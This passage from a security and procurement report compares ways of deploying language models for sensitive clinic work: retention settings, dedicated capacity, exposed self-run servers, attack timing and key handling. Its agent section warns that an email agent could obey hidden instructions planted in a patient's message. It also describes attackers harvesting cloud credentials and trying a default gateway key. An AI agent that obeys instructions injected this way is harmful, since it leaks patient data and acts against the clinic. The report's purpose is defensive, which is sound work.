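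| Shared interface with stricter settings | Most stored copies of the text, and cache sharing between the customer's own clients | Missing features, and fewer records to investigate after an incident | $108, or $119 with processing in one region |
| Dedicated capacity | Delays caused by other tenants; their leftover data too, if the engine is separate | A large minimum bill | About $36,500 (assumed unit price) |
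| Open weights run by the customer | Other companies' requests in the same engine, and the model provider's access to the text | Exposed servers, late fixes and dependence on a few staff | About $20,850 (assumed rent and wages) |

A customer that runs an open model on rented machines still has to trust the cloud provider, unless it uses confidential computing. It also can't run Claude or GPT-6, because their weights aren't public.

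### Stricter settings on a shared service

Stricter settings cost little, but they are easy to undo by accident. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that zero retention is set separately for each organisation, so a new organisation starts without it. Anthropic also doesn't block features that fall outside the arrangement, so a programmer who switches to batch processing to save money sends the company's prompts to a system that keeps them for 29 days.

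Anthropic's arrangement for US health data is safer in this respect. If a programmer tries to use batch processing, uploaded files or code execution, the service rejects the request with an error. It still accepts requests that use a few tools that run on the customer's own machines, although the agreement doesn't cover those tools.

The newest models can also conflict with strict limits on data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 among the models that require 30 days' retention by default on every cloud. Eligible customers can use it without retention for a limited time, until Anthropic introduces monitoring that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero retention. A company that depends on zero retention may therefore have to stay with an older model or allow retention in one workspace. Anthropic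 permits such exceptions, but not in the default workspace.

These settings reduce what a thief can find in storage, but they don't prevent leaks like the one with GLM-5.3.

### What "dedicated" capacity separates

Microsoft calls its provisioned units "your own share of the Azure OpenAI service" and says it introduced them mainly to keep response times low and steady. A customer could get those response times and still share an engine and its memory with other tenants.

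A buyer who wants isolation should ask whether any other customer's requests run in the same engine, and whether the provider wipes the machine before giving it to someone else. Cohere's Model Vault comes closer to what most people mean by "dedicated", since each customer gets a separate deployment. The customer still depends on the provider's staff and internal credentials. The Fireworks attacker got in with internal credentials, and separate engines alone would not have prevented that.

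Buyers can also misread the word "reservation". *Azure OpenAI PTU vs PAYG* quotes Microsoft's guidance that a reservation fixes the price but doesn't guarantee capacity. Customers should create the deployment before buying the reservation.

### How many self-run servers are exposed

The best-known figure cited against self-run deployment is the security company Intruder's count of one million exposed AI services. Marr explains in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that Intruder searched public records of web certificates for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or were linked to popular AI tools. It found about two million hosts, with about one million services that anyone could reach. But many of those services may have had a login, and some may have had nothing to do with AI.

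Intruder found more than 5,200 reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models, and sent the message "Hello" to those that listed a model. 1,652 servers, or about 31%, answered without requiring a password. Of more than 12,000 reachable copies of Open WebUI, a chat interface, only 24 lacked a login.

Default settings probably explain much of this difference. Open WebUI normally requires users to create an account, while Ollama has no login at all. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), Ollama's maintainers have repeatedly turned down code that would add a login, and tell users to put another program in front of it. In February, LeakIX found 12,269 Ollama servers without a login. About 1,000 of them still had a flaw from 2024 that lets an attacker take over the server.

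Other surveys give very different totals because they measure different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once in the scans, and many were on home networks, where addresses often change, so the total may count some machines more than once. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. That is close to the 25,000 to 30,000 servers that longform.social estimated in May from two search engines.

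Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools in July, up from about 183,000 nine months earlier. A tool that Censys finds may still require a login. Some apparent growth also comes from better searching. Cisco found 1,139 Ollama servers through the search engine Shodan in September 2025, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) found over 25,000 in April 2026, partly because Shodan had improved its index.

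None of these surveys gives the share of self-run systems that are exposed, because nobody can count the properly hidden ones. They do show that thousands of people have made a basic mistake. Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes one setting, which people do when they want to use the model from another computer.

### How soon attackers arrive

GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 88% of these in eleven days. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the US has, apparently to find out which model would respond and whether a server gave free access to a commercial one. GreyNoise believes a professional attacker was building a list of targets. It says security researchers were probably behind the other campaign in its report. The data is good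 evidence that someone will find an open server, but it doesn't show how often these probes lead to a break-in.

Operators may have only hours to patch a flaw after it is published. In April an attacker tried to exploit a flaw in LMDeploy, another inference engine, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Anyone who could send the model an image link could use the flaw to make the server fetch an internal address. Over eight minutes, the attacker tried to collect the server's cloud credentials and looked for databases on the same machine. The target was a decoy, and nobody had published code for the attack.

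An operator who installs updates once a week would meet a 12.5-hour deadline only about 7% of the time. But the LMDeploy project had posted the advisory on its own page three days earlier, so an operator who followed that page had about 84 hours. If the fix was already available when the advisory appeared there, weekly updates would have met the longer deadline about half the time. Larger projects may attract attackers even sooner. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of attempted attacks on LiteLLM on the day the project fixed a serious flaw.

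Meeting such deadlines requires enough staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time employees can cover. Most organisations will instead rely on one or two engineers to answer alerts at night, and that cover can lapse when they take holidays or change jobs.

### When self-running makes sense

Keeping the model off the internet is an inexpensive remedy for most of the exposed servers. A hospital can put its engine on an internal network, allow connections only from the letter-writing program and block outgoing traffic except to the places the engine needs to reach. Outsiders then can't reach a new flaw directly, so the engineers have days to install the fix. longform.social found few exposed copies of vLLM and says this is probably because companies put production systems behind other programs. The surveys are therefore a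 poor guide to how well a competent team would do.

Such a team should not rely on the engine's own password check. Halo Security describes a flaw that let attackers get past vLLM's check in versions 0.3.0 to 0.21.x. A separate program in front of the engine should check each user's identity. It should also log requests, since Ollama doesn't do so by default.

In return, the organisation gets an engine that handles no other company's requests. If the engine has a fault like the one at Cloudflare, the leaked text stays among its own employees. That can still be serious, for example if a nurse receives part of a disciplinary letter, so the personnel department may need its own engine. The organisation also decides how long to keep logs and can install a fix the same evening instead of waiting for a provider. When something looks wrong, its engineers can inspect the machine.

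Self-run deployment is therefore a reasonable choice for an organisation that already runs important servers around the clock, has enough work to keep the processors busy and can do the job with an open model. A firm that runs its own model because it distrusts providers, but has nobody to look after the system, would probably become less safe.

### A clinic's decision

Suppose the clinic with 3,000 letters a month is in the US and has twelve doctors and a part-time IT contractor. It wants a model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients, and a doctor will read every letter before it goes out.

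The notes contain diagnoses, medicines, names and dates of birth, which the clinic classes as its most sensitive data. US law requires a business associate agreement, a contract that binds a supplier to the health-privacy rules. The clinic considers Anthropic's API and lists the conditions that must be met before it sends a real letter.

| What must be true | Evidence the clinic has | What is missing |
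|---|---|---|
| The agreement covers this use | A signed agreement, and test requests showing that the service rejects excluded features | A way to stop staff from pasting letters into Anthropic's web console, which the agreement doesn't cover |
| The provider deletes the text on time | Published terms | Written confirmation for this account; text that the safety systems flag can stay for two years |
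| Other tenants can't read the letters | Documentation that separates caches by organisation, and a clean four-request test | A test for leftover memory with two accounts on one machine |
| The clinic can tell patients about a leak | A log of each letter's record number, time and model | Nothing |

The most important gap is in the third row. A clinic of this size can't make a large provider close it, but it can make a leak less harmful. Before sending a request, the clinic's software replaces each name with a code, removes the address and turns the date of birth into an age. It restores the real details when the draft returns. A stranger who received part of a letter would see a diagnosis but probably couldn't tell whose it was. A rare disease in a small town could still identify someone, so doctors write those letters themselves.

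The clinic chooses the shared interface with the health-data arrangement and buys it directly from Anthropic. A gateway would need its own agreement and would add another company that sees the notes. Dedicated capacity would cost more than 300 times as much, and the clinic might still share the engine with other customers. The clinic can't run the model itself because its contractor works two days a week.

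The clinic picks Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work and which isn't on the list of models with compulsory 30-day retention. It sets up a separate organisation for patient letters, because an administrator can't turn off the health-data arrangement once it's on, and other departments may need the features it blocks. A partner signs a note accepting the remaining risk.

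The note also lists the events that would reopen the decision:

- Anthropic discloses a leak between tenants, or the weekly cache test gives a different result.
- Anthropic changes its retention rules or retires the model.
- The clinic wants the model to send letters itself or look things up in patient records.
- A provider offers a separate engine with attestation at a price the clinic can afford.
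- The clinic joins a hospital group that has its own operations team.

### Marketing text and an agent with a mailbox

For marketing text, the clinic can reasonably use a gateway. It will publish the text anyway, so a leak does little harm, and a gateway makes it easy to try cheaper models. The main risk is a stolen key, but with prepaid credits and automatic top-up switched off, a thief can spend only what is left in the account. If the clinic brought its own provider key, it would avoid the gateway's fee and shared cache, but the gateway would then hold a key to the clinic's provider account. For $108 of work a month, prepaid credits seem the better choice. Announcements under embargo need stricter handling until they are released.

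An agent that can read and send email is harder to secure because none of the five arrangements protects it from prompt injection. A model on the clinic's own server might follow a patient's hidden instructions as readily as a hosted one. The clinic should first limit what the agent can do. It could let the agent read one folder and write drafts for an employee to send. A small separate program should hold the email token so that the model has no access to it.

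Anthropic's ready-made service for running agents keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, and the health-data arrangement doesn't cover that service. So the clinic would have to build the agent on the ordinary API and run the email tools itself. Until someone has red-teamed the agent, it should handle only appointment requests from invented patients.

### Precautions under any arrangement

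Buyers can reduce the risk of a leak by sending the provider less text, since a provider can't leak what it never receives. A letter about a blood test, for example, requires the result and perhaps the last two appointments, but not the patient's full history.

A filter on the organisation's own machine should check each request for passwords and keys before it goes to the provider, and block any request that contains one. Staff can test the filter by sending a canary, which is a fake password or key. If the canary reaches the provider, the filter has failed.

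Each program should have its own key, with access to one service and a daily spending limit. Short lifetimes also help, because a thief who copies a 90-day key on its tenth day can use it for another 80 days, but a stolen one-hour token works for at most an hour. Companies that run their own gateway should replace its default password, since Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers trying LiteLLM's example key, "sk-1234".

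Work of different sensitivity, such as patient letters, marketing and experiments, belongs in separate accounts with different keys. A key stolen from a student's experiment then can't open the patient letters.

If a provider announces that one model leaked data between two dates, an organisation that keeps its own logs can list the affected documents within minutes. The logs should record the time, account, model, request identifier and the document's internal number, but not its text.

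A team can **practise replacing a key** by creating a new one, moving its programs to it, cancelling the old one and checking that the old one no longer works. The October attack on LiteLLM succeeded because nobody had cancelled a leaked key. The first rehearsal usually reveals a forgotten script that still needs the old key.

The clinic should practise changing supplier, because access can disappear without warning. Anthropic apologised to customers when Claude Fable 5 became unavailable, and Zeabur decided to close after its break-in. The clinic could keep 50 invented cases, with letters its doctors have approved, and run the cases through a second model every few months to check whether the results are still good enough. It also has to sign the second supplier's health-data agreement in advance, or it won't be able to send that supplier any real letters when it needs to switch.
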